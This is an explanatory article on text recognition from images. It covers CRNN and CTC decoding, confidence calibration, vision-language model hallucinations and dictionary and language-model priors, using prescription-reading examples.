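# Text Recognition from Images and the Confident Misreading of Illegible Characters

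## What text recognition does and the three ways it can answer

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can store, search and edit. The image may be a scanned page, a photograph of a shop sign or a frame from a camera pointed at a screen, and the text may be printed or handwritten. Banks use OCR to process cheques, border posts use it on passports, roadside cameras use it on number plates, and libraries use it to make scanned books searchable.

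Hospitals have uses for text recognition too, because much medical information is still on paper or on the display of a machine that cannot send it elsewhere. Froese, Dian and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision for Continuous Bedside Pharmacological Data Extraction*, pointed an ordinary webcam at an infusion pump, the device that feeds a drug into a vein, and sent the text from its display directly to a program that logs a patient's other measurements. The alternative is typing the information by hand, which also produces errors. In a simulation reported in *Development of novel optical character recognition system to reduce recording time*, OCR recorded prescription lists faster than manual typing and with a lower error rate.

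### From single characters to whole pages

Early machines compared one character at a time with stored shapes and could read only one typeface. By the 1970s commercial systems could handle almost any printed font, but reading character by character remained the usual method for decades. Long, He and Yao (2018), in *Scene Text Detection and Recognition*, list the sub-problems that researchers worked on separately: reducing the picture to black and white, separating the lines, cutting each line into characters, recognising each character, and correcting the resulting word. A bad cut spoils the later steps, because if blur joins two letters, for example, the recogniser receives a shape that isn't a letter. Photographs were harder still because they contained odd fonts, glare, camera shake, and bricks or leaves that resemble writing. Long and colleagues judge that the older methods could hardly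 handle blurred pictures.

The next generation of systems stopped cutting the image into separate characters. Neural networks learned from transcribed images which visual features matter, and they read a word or a line as a sequence. A well-known design from 2016, the convolutional recurrent neural network (CRNN), divides the image of a word into narrow vertical strips and estimates how likely each character is in each strip. A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then converts these estimates into a string, so the system never has to find the exact boundaries between letters.

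Many users are now moving to vision-language models (VLMs), large models that take images and text as input and write text one token, or word fragment, at a time. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The user supplies a page and an instruction such as "extract all text". On standard tests, VLMs often match or beat the older OCR pipelines, and the same model can also work out the page layout and answer questions about the contents. Strong expectations about language also influence what VLMs write. The older pipelines applied such expectations in a final word-correction step, but in a VLM they are part of the component that writes every character.

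### One smudged digit

Suppose a prescription orders a 60 mg dose and a damp thumb has smudged the 6. Froese and colleagues found that 5, 6, 8 and 9 became interchangeable when their software had not cleaned up the picture well enough, so 50, 60, 80 and 90 are all live candidates. An OCR system can respond in three ways:

- It can return "80 mg" and nothing else. This is a misreading, a wrong string that the system presents as if it had read it.
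- It can report that it could not read the dose. This is a refusal, and it may cover the whole page or a single character.
- It can return "80 mg" with a mark on the 8. This is a tagged guess, a reading that comes with a warning about the unreliable part.

If the system had guessed 60 without marking it as a guess, the output would have been correct, but the pharmacist would have had no more reason to trust it, because an unmarked correct guess looks the same as a wrong one.

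Editors of damaged manuscripts have marks for both kinds of doubt. An editor who follows the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for digital editions, can put a doubtful passage in an *&lt;unclear&gt;* tag and add the reason for the difficulty and a degree of certainty. For traces that nobody can recognise, EpiDoc, a related standard for ancient inscriptions and papyri, prescribes a gap with the reason "illegible". EpiDoc also lets editors record doubt about whether there were any characters there.

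A refusal shows the problem to someone who can fix it. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, studied a phone app that photographs a prescription, extracts the medicines, and shows each one on a card that the user can turn into a reminder. If the OCR step reports too little confidence, the app asks for another photograph. Jayaraman ranks a card for a medicine that is not on the prescription as the worst failure, followed by a wrong detail on a correct medicine. A missing card ranks last because the user still has the paper. This ranking is a design choice rather than a clinical finding, but it is hard to dispute. In a small test on 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, a set of rules that dropped unsupported medicines, together with the confidence check, cut the number of false cards from 45 to 1. The rules removed no correct medicines,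 but there were few to remove because the app found only 8% of the medicines. A later version with a larger model found 67%, with no false cards.

Pharmacy staff refuse in much the same way. Modi, Khumalo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, showed five badly written prescriptions to 59 South African pharmacy workers, most of them students or interns, and let them answer "unsure". "Unsure" was the most common answer for every prescription. Outside the test, 98% had asked a colleague for help with bad handwriting and 80% said they contacted the prescriber. About a third hesitated to contact the prescriber, some because they feared looking incompetent and some because prescribers were hard to reach or rude.

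The same people also misread. Asked about a blood pressure drug at 4 mg, 11% gave the dose as 4 g. Someone might catch that error at the shelf, since 4 g would take a thousand 4 mg tablets, but an 80 in place of a 60 offers no such clue. Misread letters are easier to catch than misread digits, because most wrong strings of letters are not words, while almost any string of digits is a possible number. The pump reader of Froese and colleagues sometimes produced "tentanyl" for "fentanyl", which a nurse or a word list can correct. Once the text has moved into another program without its image, nobody using it there has anything to check it against. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dose of 50 that becomes 500 and looks exactly like a correct reading when it reaches the pharmacist.

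A blank field is a weak form of refusal because it looks the same whether the doctor wrote nothing or the model failed to read the writing, so a user cannot tell which blanks to check. Somil and colleagues gave 200 real Indian prescriptions to four leading VLMs of mid-2026, three times each, to transcribe into a structured record. Where the writing was blurred or partial but human annotators could still read it, the models left between 19% and 24% of fields blank. Where the page held nothing, they filled in between 7% and 21% of fields. The benchmark's main score for difficult handwriting gives a blank the same zero as a completely wrong answer. That is fair as a measure of reading skill, but a developer who trained a model for that score would have no reason to teach it to leave uncertain fields blank.

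### Measuring doubt

Most OCR systems attach a confidence score to their output, usually derived from their internal probabilities. According to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the guidance for a commercial document-reading service, a score of 0.95 means the reading is likely to be right 19 times out of 20. Customers use the score to decide which results to accept and which to send to a person. Microsoft gives the example of accepting every result that scores 0.80 or more.

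Sorting of this kind depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated system gives 1,000 readings a score of 0.90 each, about 900 of them are right. If only 700 are right, the system is overconfident, and a clerk who accepts them all lets through 300 errors instead of the expected 100. Researchers have methods for measuring and correcting calibration. But even perfect calibration describes only the batch as a whole, so the scores don't show which 100 or so readings are wrong.

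The app in Jayaraman's study averaged its confidence score over all the characters on a page, so a page of crisp letterhead with one garbled drug line still scored well. In 15 of the 49 photographs, the OCR step found no prescription line at all, but 11 of those 15 still passed the confidence check.

If a system can refuse to answer, its error rate means little without its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers itself instead of refusing or passing on. Any system can look accurate by refusing nearly everything. With its threshold at 0.87, Jayaraman's app accepted 73% of the photographs, but in 42% of the accepted ones the drug name was not readable in the OCR text. Raising the threshold to around 0.91 reduced that 42% to zero, but also reduced coverage to 41%. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

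### Measuring error

The standard measure of transcription quality is the character error rate (CER). To compute it, count the characters that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to correct the transcription, and divide by the length of the true text (N):

CER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here is the smudged prescription again, as a full line of 50 characters including spaces:

    Page:     Take one 60 mg tablet by mouth every night at ten.
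    Reading:  Take one 80 mg tablet by mouth every night at ten.

One substitution in 50 characters gives a CER of 2%. A reading with the correct dose that dropped one letter from "tablet" and another from "every" would have a CER of 4%, twice as high, but would be harmless to the patient. Word error rate (WER) is the same calculation for words and has the same weakness. *Medication Extraction and Drug Interaction Chatbot* reports a CER of 1.55% for drug names on 150 medicine packages. That is a good result, but the CER alone doesn't show whether the remaining errors left the names recognisable or turned one drug into another.

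Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) object in *When Low CER is Not Enough* that character error rate (CER) treats all errors as equal, even though getting a few characters wrong can replace one person's name with another's.

### Unreadable text and misread text

Text is illegible when the image does not contain enough information to settle what the characters are. People often use the word loosely to cover a different failure, in which the characters are clear but the system returns something else. Lee and colleagues describe the difference in VLMs as filling in missing visual evidence versus overriding evidence that is present. For example, a model shown the typo "prbolem" in clean print will often return "problem".

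The correct output differs between the two cases. When a digit has been lost from the image, a model can honestly only refuse or give a guess marked as one, and the remedy is a new photograph or a call to the doctor. The correct answer for "prbolem" is legible on the page, so a new photograph would not help, and the image would pass a quality check. Researchers therefore need a different test for each case. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a benchmark of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, occlusion and low contrast to measure whether models can tell reliable visual information from unreliable. Lee and colleagues alter the characters themselves and then print them cleanly.

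Gardella and colleagues distinguish errors differently, by what the output is based on. If damage makes an "e" look like a "c" and the system returns "c", they call it a recognition error, because the mistake follows the shapes on the page. If the system returns a word that fits the context but has no visual support or contradicts the image, they call it a hallucination. By this definition, systems can hallucinate on both damaged and clean text. The older systems mostly make recognition errors. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. On real scans, the VLMs made errors that the traditional systems did not, including endless repetition and text in the wrong script.

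In practice, the boundary depends on who is reading and what image they are given. Somil and colleagues settled it by having two annotators label each field independently and a reviewer resolve their disagreements. Jayaraman found a case that human readers would have missed. The app read none of the medicines on the handwritten sheets, which looked like the result of bad handwriting until Jayaraman inspected the images the recogniser received. Because of a fault, the app's code cropped sloping lines from the photograph with upright boxes, and one 50-pixel line arrived in a crop 120 pixels tall, which the recogniser read as blank. With tilted boxes and the same handwriting, the number of drug names that could be found in the OCR text rose from 14 to 34 out of 45.

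## How a neural network reads a smudged word slice by slice

Suppose a photograph shows the word "cat" with a smudge over the middle letter, which could now be an "a" or an "o". A spelling check can't settle which, because "cot" is also a word. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) introduced the CRNN. Its convolutional layers turn the picture into a row of slices, its recurrent layers relate the slices to one another and estimate the characters, and its transcription layer applies the CTC rule. The recurrent layers output a set of numbers that still includes the uncertainty about the smudged letter, but the transcription layer normally discards that uncertainty.

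### From pixels to slices

The program first converts the word image to greyscale and scales it to a height of 32 pixels. During training, Shi and colleagues stretched or squeezed every image to a width of 100 pixels. They kept the proportions of test images, with a minimum width of 100 pixels.

The convolutional layers slide small filters, most of them three pixels square, across the image. Each filter produces a high number wherever it finds its pattern, such as an edge or a curve, and later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones. Between convolutional layers, pooling layers shrink the result by keeping only the highest number in each small block.

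The pooling largely determines how many slices come out. The first two pooling layers halve both width and height, so a 100-pixel image becomes 50 columns wide and then 25. The next two halve only the height. Shi and colleagues chose this shape to keep more columns, which helps with narrow letters such as "i" and "l". The last convolution uses a filter two columns wide with no padding at the edges, and this costs one more column. In width and height, the sequence is:

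    100 × 32 → 50 × 16 → 25 × 8 → 25 × 4 → 25 × 2 → 24 × 1

Shi and colleagues report 25 slices, but *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (2019) lists the size after every layer and shows 24 slices after the last one. Each slice is a list of 512 numbers. An image of this width typically holds about ten characters, so each character spans two or three slices.

Neighbouring slices are four pixels apart, but each depends on a much wider strip of the image, called its receptive field. Every filter combines a column with those beside it, so the strip widens from layer to layer. Adding up the filter widths gives a strip 46 pixels wide and as tall as the image. The strips overlap so much that a smudge 10 pixels wide can affect as many as 14 of the 24 slices. Pixels near the middle of a strip usually affect the slice more than those at its edges, because more paths through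 the network connect them to it.

A reader of this kind cannot return more characters than it has slices, which hardly matters for single words but can matter for whole lines. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current slice-based reader from the Chinese company Baidu, and *A Free Lunch?* (Kiessling, 2026) adapts it for historical documents. The default settings shrank every line to a width of 320 pixels, which at eight pixels per slice left 40 slices, too few for even a moderately long historical line. Kiessling let the width grow with the line and raised the height from 48 to 96 pixels. On a set of medieval manuscripts, the extra height alone cut the CER by between 8.3 and 11.5 percentage points, depending on the size of the model, so some of the apparent difficulty of the handwriting came from detail lost in resizing.

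### Context from the rest of the word

The CRNN's recurrent layers are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry forward a summary of the steps so far. One LSTM runs along the slices from left to right and another from right to left. The CRNN combines their outputs, then does the same with a second pair, so the resulting numbers for each slice depend on the whole word. Shi and colleagues give the example of "il", where comparing the heights of the two strokes makes both letters easier to identify.

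In *Memory Matters*, Guo, Tu and colleagues (2016) tested a similar design on photographs of house numbers. A convolutional network that labelled each window of the image separately, and then merged repeated labels, got only 23% of the numbers right, although it identified 92% of isolated digits. Their version with recurrent layers and CTC got 91%. This difference overstates what context contributes, because the simpler system had no blank label, so it had to label every space between digits as a digit and could never output a repeated digit, as in "33". *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* has a cleaner comparison. Its version of the CRNN read 78.4% of test words correctly, and the same network without the recurrent layers read 69.5%.

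Context can also affect how the network reads a smudge. If "cat" was much more common than "cot" among the training words, a clear "c" and "t" may raise the probability of an "a" between them, even though the network has no dictionary. It is unclear how often this happens. In *SVTRv2*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that CTC readers seldom encode linguistic information, and they built an extra training module so that theirs would.

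Finally, the network computes a score for every label in every slice. A common set has 37 labels: 26 letters, 10 digits and the blank. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If z(k) is the score of label k, then

p(k) = exp(z(k)) ÷ (sum of exp(z(j)) over all labels j)

The results are all positive and add up to 1.

### From slices to a string

The network now has 24 sets of probabilities, and the word has three letters. CTC bridges the difference. Graves et al. (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, developed it for sequences in which nobody has marked where each label begins and ends. Choosing one label for each slice gives what researchers call a path. To turn a path into a string, the program first merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, the example in Shi and colleagues is:

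    --hh-e-l-ll-oo--  →  hello

The blank in the middle of the l's preserves the double letter. Without it, the program would merge them all and return "helo".

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Many paths collapse to the same string, so the probability of a string is a sum:

P(string) = sum, over all paths that collapse to the string, of p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

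Here T is the number of slices, π₁ is the path's label in slice 1, and p₁(π₁) is the probability the network assigns to that label in slice 1.

Now take the smudged letter by itself. Suppose that it occupies two slices and that only three labels have any probability. The numbers are invented:

| | a | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Slice 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Three choices in each of two slices make nine paths, which collapse to five strings:

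| String | Paths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| a | aa (0.20), a- (0.15), -a (0.08) | 0.43 |
| o | oo (0.09), o- (0.09), -o (0.06) | 0.24 |
| ao | ao (0.15) | 0.15 |
| oa | oa (0.12) | 0.12 |
| (empty) | -- (0.06) | 0.06 |

The best answer is "a", but by the network's own numbers it is probably wrong. Some of the doubt is about how many letters the smudge hides. If we knew it hid exactly one, we could rule out the last three rows, and the probability of "a" would rise to 0.43 ÷ 0.67, or about 64%.

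Nine paths are easy to add up by hand, but a five-letter word with no double letters has about 20 million paths over 24 slices, and training needs the sum for every image. The CRNN uses the forward-backward algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that stores partial sums and reuses them. The forward half is enough to get the total for "a" above. It uses the string with a blank on each side (blank, a, blank). After slice 1, the paths still on the first blank have a total of 0.2, and those that have reached the "a" have 0.5. In slice 2, a path can be on the "a" if it was on either of these before, which gives (0.2 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.28. It can be on the closing blank only if it was on the "a" before, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two add up to 0.43, as in the table. The five-letter word has 11 positions (five letters and six blanks) and 24 slices, so the algorithm needs 264 running totals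 instead of 20 million products.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct word more probable by minimising the negative logarithm of this sum. Because the sum covers every possible placement of the letters, each training example needs only a picture and the word it shows, with no labels for where each letter is.

When the network reads a new image, the ideal output is the string with the highest total. Shi and colleagues note that no practical algorithm finds it exactly, so they use a shortcut called greedy decoding, which takes the most probable label in each slice and collapses the resulting path. In the example, "a" is the most probable label in both slices, so the path is "aa" and the program returns "a" without showing the user that "o" had a probability of 0.24.

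A developer could also return a confidence score, but would have to choose which one. For the same reading of the same smudge, the path "aa" has a probability of 0.20, the string "a" has 0.43, and the two winning labels average 0.45. A threshold that suits one recognizer may therefore be useless for another that calculates its score differently.

Greedy decoding can also pick the wrong string because it assumes that the most probable path leads to the most probable string, as Yin, Wu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scene Text Recognition with Sliding Convolutional Character Models*. Suppose a letter is so faint that the network gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4 in both of its slices. The best path is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so the program returns nothing. Yet the three paths that collapse to "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Other decoding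 methods compare whole strings, often using a dictionary or a language model.

### No label for "illegible"

The CRNN cannot flag a smudge, however bad, because the probabilities in each slice must add up to 1 and are shared among only the known characters and the blank. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. If "a" scores 9 and "o" scores 8, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, ignoring the other labels. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same probabilities. After softmax, a slice that strongly resembles both letters can therefore be indistinguishable from one that barely resembles either.

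A model that has no label for a shape may read it as a character it knows. According to *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*, researchers used to leave punctuation marks and other special characters out of the training data because the standard tests didn't include them, and the resulting models read these characters as letters or digits. Adding them to the training data raised accuracy on one test set from 87.9% to 90.3%. Illegible letters pose the same problem, but nobody has added a label for them.

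A blank means that no new character starts here, so it can't mark a character as illegible. Yin and colleagues built a reader that slides a window along the text and outputs a blank whenever the window is not centred on a character. Blanks are a normal part of the output for every clean word, and the collapse rule deletes them all. If the network output a blank for a smudged "a" in "cat", the user would receive "ct" with no sign that a letter was missing.

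Adding a 38th label for illegible characters would be a small change to the network. The harder part would be supplying training images with the illegible characters marked. A computer program drew all 8 million training images for the original CRNN, so each came with the correct word. Collections of real photographs contain unreadable words, but the people who prepare them usually set those words aside.

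The International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) runs competitions whose datasets became standard tests. *ICDAR 2015 Competition on Robust Reading* (Karatzas, Gomez-Bigorda and colleagues, 2015) introduced 1,670 pictures taken in Singapore with Google Glass, a camera worn like spectacles, by people who did not try to aim it at text. Annotators marked 17,548 regions and sorted them into "care" and "do not care". In a second pass they checked the words in random order and without their surroundings, so that context would not influence their judgement of what was readable. Unreadable words went into the "do not care" group, which did not affect a system's score, and the word recognition task left them out altogether. A system that invented a word for every unreadable sign would therefore have scored the same as one that gave no output for them.

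A developer also could not simply reuse these marks to train an "illegible" label, because the "do not care" group includes text in non-Latin scripts and all words of one or two characters, many of them clear. A developer could instead drop the whole group, as in *Cascaded Segmentation-Detection Networks for Word-Level Text Spotting* (2017), which describes a system that locates words in photographs without transcribing them and that learned only from the remaining words.

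Researchers later also cut the ICDAR 2015 test set from 2,077 word images to 1,811, without stating clear criteria. The CRNN in the 2019 comparison scored 64.2% on the full set and 69.4% on the shorter one, which implies that it read only about 29% of the 266 discarded images correctly. Some of those images may have been hard for reasons other than legibility, but removing them made the model look more accurate than it was.

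A newer method of cleaning training data removes difficult text automatically. PP-OCRv6 uses a procedure from its predecessor in which another recogniser scores every training line. Lines with an average confidence below 0.80 count as difficult or noisy, those above 0.97 as trivial, and the developers found the range from 0.95 to 0.97 the most useful. When Kiessling applied the lower limit to historical lines in French, Latin and Spanish, it rejected 17% of them, compared with about 3% of the original training data. A model trained without the filter then read just over half of the rejected lines with a CER of 15% or less. It transcribed some perfectly, although the filter had scored them between 0.55 and 0.68. In those cases the score was low because the filter's recogniser was unfamiliar with the writing. The score alone doesn't distinguish unfamiliar writing from unreadable writing or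 from a mistake in the transcription.

### Why the probabilities form spikes

In the two-slice example the probability is spread fairly evenly, but in real CTC output the blank usually dominates most of the slices and each character appears as a short spike. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney describe this pattern in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021).

Zeyer and colleagues start their explanation by counting paths. Suppose the correct string is a single "a" and there are five slices. The "a" can begin and end anywhere, which allows 15 paths. Together these paths contain 75 labels, of which 40 are blanks and 35 are a's. At the start of training the network gives all 15 paths equal probability, so the first adjustment slightly favours the blank. Paths with more blanks then become more probable, and the next adjustment favours the blank more strongly. They simulated this with a model that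 ignored its input. The probability of the blank settled at 0.72, above the 0.53 that counting alone would give. With 24 slices, blanks make up a larger share of the labels from the start, at 64%.

The effect can even prevent a network from learning. Zeyer and colleagues constructed a task simple enough that any model should be able to solve it, and proved that a network without context, trained with CTC from a neutral start, would end up returning only blanks. This is another reason CTC readers need layers that combine information from the whole word.

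Training also favours extreme probabilities directly. The CTC loss reaches zero only when the network puts all its probability on the correct string, so uncertainty in any slice can keep it above zero. The loss therefore keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 long after the network reads a training image correctly. *Reinterpreting CTC training as iterative fitting* (2019) gives a similar account. It adds that the blank has an advantage because it fills more than half of the padded string that CTC uses in training (six of the 11 positions for a five-letter word).

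These spikes make it hard to get a useful confidence score from the slices. In a five-letter word, for example, 19 slices might be blanks at 0.99, while four clear letters have spikes at 0.98 and a smudged letter has a spike at 0.45. The average over all slices is an excellent 0.97, the average over the five letters is 0.87, and the product of all 24 numbers is 0.34. Only the product gives a clear warning, but it would also be low for a long line of clear text, because it shrinks with every additional slice. The lowest spike would identify the smudged letter, but a single score for the whole word hides it. Similar averaging over a whole page let garbled drug lines pass the confidence check in Jayaraman's prescription app.

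A spike marks where the network has located a letter, but the probability in that slice may still be split between letters, with 0.55 for "a" and 0.43 for "o". In principle, CTC training can produce such a split if the training set contains many similar smudges and the true letter is sometimes "a" and sometimes "o". A dataset without unreadable words contains few such cases, so the network has few examples from which to learn these splits.

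Some researchers have tried to soften the spikes. *AdaMER-CTC* (2024), a work on speech recognition, refers to the problem as "overconfident peaky prediction" and describes a remedy that others had already used in OCR. It changes the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = CTC loss − β × H

H is the entropy of only the paths that collapse to the correct string, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over them, and β sets the strength of the effect. The change therefore encourages uncertainty about where the letters fall, but does not directly encourage uncertainty between "cat" and "cot". Only a separate calibration test can establish whether the resulting scores match the reader's accuracy.

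### Slice-based readers from 2015 to 2026

Shi and colleagues trained the CRNN for about 50 hours on computer-generated images and tested it on real photographs without further training. With no dictionary, it read 78.2% of the words correctly in IIIT5k, a collection of images from the internet, and 80.8% in Street View Text, which comes from Google Street View. It scored 89.4% on the 2003 ICDAR test and 86.7% on the 2013 one. The 2003 score excludes words that have fewer than three characters or contain anything other than letters and digits. A competing system did better on both ICDAR tests, but it could only choose from a fixed list of 90,000 words and had 490 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The CRNN had 8.3 million and could output any string, including a telephone number.

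By 2019 many researchers preferred attention decoders, which write one character at a time. For each new character, the decoder gives every slice a weight, then uses the weighted average of the slices and the characters it has already written to predict the next one. It stops when it predicts a special end label. *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models* (2020) describes these decoders as learning a character-level language model, whereas CTC treats the characters as more independent. In the 2019 comparison, attention decoders were more accurate than CTC by 1.7 percentage points on regular text and 2.6 on irregular text, but they took 17.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.1 for CTC. They also supplied missing or covered letters, such as the "a" in "Hard" and the "S" in "HOUSE". These guesses were right, but the output did not distinguish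 them from visible letters. *2D-CTC for Scene Text Recognition* (2019) points out that an early mistake can also spread, because a wrong character may shift the weights for the characters after it. Attention decoders have no label for illegible text either. In the 2019 comparison, none of the 24 readers correctly read 644 of the 8,539 test images, and heavy occlusion and low resolution were among the causes.

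CTC has stayed in use because it is fast. Du and colleagues report that it remains popular in OCR applications, and their own CTC reader was faster and more accurate than most of the attention-based readers they compared it with. They also note that attention decoders generally stop at 25 characters. *LRANet++* (2025), a system that finds and reads text in photographs, also uses CTC for efficiency. Baidu combines the two approaches. In *PP-OCRv5* (2026), an attention decoder guides the training of a CTC reader. PP-OCRv6 also trains with a second decoder, which acts as an implicit language model and is removed before the reader is used. PP-OCRv6 no longer has LSTMs, and its larger versions use self-attention to compare every slice directly with every other. The slices, the blank and the collapse rule are still the same as in 2015.

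Kiessling reports that the original combination of convolution, LSTMs and CTC still dominates the transcription of historical documents, where it underlies the widely used programs kraken, Calamari and Tesseract 4. Large VLMs have had little success there because of their cost, because they need huge amounts of training data, and because they tend to produce text with no basis in the image. Small readers can also be more accurate. After further training on medieval manuscripts, a version of PP-OCRv6 with 16 million parameters made fewer character errors in French, Latin and Spanish than Medusa, a reader built on a VLM with 9 billion parameters. Medusa did better in Occitan and Czech, which were heavily represented in its training data.

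On Baidu's own tests, the largest PP-OCRv6 reader got 83.2% of the text right, compared with 74.9% for the best of five VLMs. Zhang and colleagues also claim that specialised readers do not hallucinate text, because CTC ties the output to visual features. Their results support a weaker claim, that these readers are more accurate than VLMs on a test designed to provoke hallucinations. The largest reader was right 93.2% of the time and the smallest 86.8%, while four VLMs scored between 72.6% and 85.0%. The smallest reader was therefore less than two points ahead of the best VLM.

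Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a reading changes when the crop around the text is looser. The largest PP-OCRv6 reader returned the same string for every crop in 75.3% of cases, up from 54.8% for the previous server model. In the remaining quarter, at least one string must have been wrong, because the text in the picture was the same each time. An ordinary user submits only one crop, and so has no second reading for comparison.

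## How dictionaries and language models change the reading

Greedy decoding uses no list of words, so a slice-based reader can turn a smudged "dog" into "dag" if the pixels slightly favour the "a". Developers have long corrected such readings with a language prior, an expectation about what the text says that is independent of the pixels. Some priors are explicit dictionaries or language models that a developer can add to the reader and remove again, while others are implicit in the spelling patterns the network learned from its training words. Priors remove many errors in ordinary prose, but they can replace a correctly read name or code with a common word, and the confidence score may rise when they do.

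### The noisy channel

The usual justification for a prior is the noisy-channel model. Someone meant to write a word, and something between the writer and the computer, such as a bad pen or a cheap camera, distorted it. The program has to work back from the distorted image to the word, and Bayes' rule tells it how:

P(word | image) = P(image | word) × P(word) ÷ P(image)

The first factor measures how well the word explains the pixels. The second, the prior, measures how common the word is in this kind of text. P(image) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it when comparing them.

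In the two-slice example, the smudged letter had a total of 0.43 for "a" and 0.24 for "o". If it stands between a clear "d" and a clear "g", these become the image scores of "dag" and "dog". The other possibilities ("daog", "doag" and "dg") are not words, so their prior is zero. "Dag" is a word, for a clump of dirty wool on a sheep, but suppose "dog" is 99 times as common:

    dag: 0.43 × 0.01 = 0.0043
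    dog: 0.24 × 0.99 = 0.2376

Dividing each product by their sum gives "dog" 98% and "dag" 2%, although the pixels favoured "a". In a novel, "dog" is the right answer and 98% is a fair figure, because about 98 of every 100 words with this smudge are "dog". However, the errors all fall on "dag", which the reader turns into "dog" every time it has this smudge.

The same ink might instead appear in the surname box of a form, where Dag is a plausible Turkish name, or in a product code, where any three letters may be equally likely. With equal priors, the result depends only on the image, and "dag" is the more likely reading at 64%. A reader that still used the prior for prose would return "dog" at 98%, and a warehouse filling an order from that product code could send the wrong part.

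The 98% also tells a reader almost nothing about the ink. If the smudge had hidden the letter completely, the prior alone would have put "dog" at 99%, so the visual evidence for "a" lowered the score by less than a percentage point. The same prior can outweigh even a clear letter. With image scores of 0.97 for "a" and 0.01 for "o", "dog" still comes out ahead, at 50.5%.

In practice, developers replace P(image | word) with the network's own output. This is an approximation, because the network estimates the reverse, the probability of a string given the image. That estimate already includes what the network has learned about common words, so adding a language model can count the same expectation twice.

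### Choosing from a dictionary

The simplest explicit prior is a list of permitted words. Shi and colleagues gave the CRNN an optional lexicon mode that works in three steps:

1. Decode the slices greedily to get a draft string.
2. Fetch every dictionary word within a small edit distance of the draft, which is the count S + D + I from the CER formula.
3. Compute the CTC probability of each of these words and return the most probable one.

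As a formula, with l′ for the draft, N_δ(l′) for the dictionary words within δ edits of it, and y for the slice probabilities:

l* = the l in N_δ(l′) with the highest p(l | y)

The second step saves time, since computing the probability of all 50,000 words in a spelling dictionary would be slow. Shi and colleagues set δ to 3 and stored the dictionary as a tree that can be searched quickly for close neighbours. Reading a word took 0.53 seconds, compared with 0.16 without the dictionary.

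The method gives every listed word the same prior, regardless of how common it is, and gives every other string a prior of zero. If the list contains both "dag" and "dog", the program returns "dag", because 0.43 is more than 0.24. If the list lacks "dag", the program can't return it, however clear the "a" is. The formula also has no option for "none of these words".

On the 2003 ICDAR test, the 50,000-word dictionary raised accuracy from 89.4% to 95.5%, which removed more than half the errors. With a separate list of 50 words for each image, accuracy reached 98.7%. On IIIT5k, lists of 1,000 words raised accuracy from 78.2% to 94.4%. The short lists included the correct answer, so these tests resemble multiple choice. The results apply where a developer can list everything that might appear, such as the drugs a pharmacy stocks, but not to text like telephone numbers, where a list of every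 possibility would not be useful.

### Weighing the image against a language model

A language model gives a probability to any string, so it can favour "dog" without forbidding "dag". Handwriting recognition systems often use an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each character from the few before it by counting sequences in a body of text. It reserves a little probability for sequences that never occur in that text.

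Beam search applies the model during decoding. The program moves through the slices from left to right and extends several partial strings at once. It merges the paths that collapse to the same string and keeps only the best candidates, perhaps 150 of them. Each candidate's score combines the two sources of evidence:

score(string) = log P_image(string) + λ × log P_language(string)

The weight λ sets how much the language model influences the reading. When λ is 0, only the image counts, and when it is 1, the formula matches the noisy-channel product. In the example, "dog" scores higher than "dag" once λ exceeds about 0.13.

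In *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library*, Tarride, Schneider and colleagues (2024) used a weight of 1.5, which had worked best on a collection of Norwegian handwriting. That weight would raise the score for "dog" from 98% to 99.8% for the same image. Developers normally choose the weight λ to minimise errors on sample text, which does not guarantee a calibrated score.

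A program can also correct the text after the reader has finished. *Revisiting N-Gram Models* (2024) favors using the language model during decoding instead, because this preserves the probabilities of the alternatives. A later corrector that receives only "dag" cannot determine whether "o" was a close second or had no support.

### What priors gain

Tarride and colleagues tested PyLaia, a CTC reader for handwriting and old print, on 12 datasets with and without a model of six-character sequences. They built each language model from the transcriptions in the training set, without extra data. Adding the language model reduced the CER on 11 of the 12 datasets, by an average of 11.9% of its previous value. On handwritten Chinese, the CER fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. Decoding took about ten times as long with the language model.

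The exception was a set of marriage records from Barcelona, all by one writer, where the language model raised the CER from 0.76% to 1.04%. Tarride and colleagues explain that when the image is easy to read, the model tends to create more errors than it corrects.

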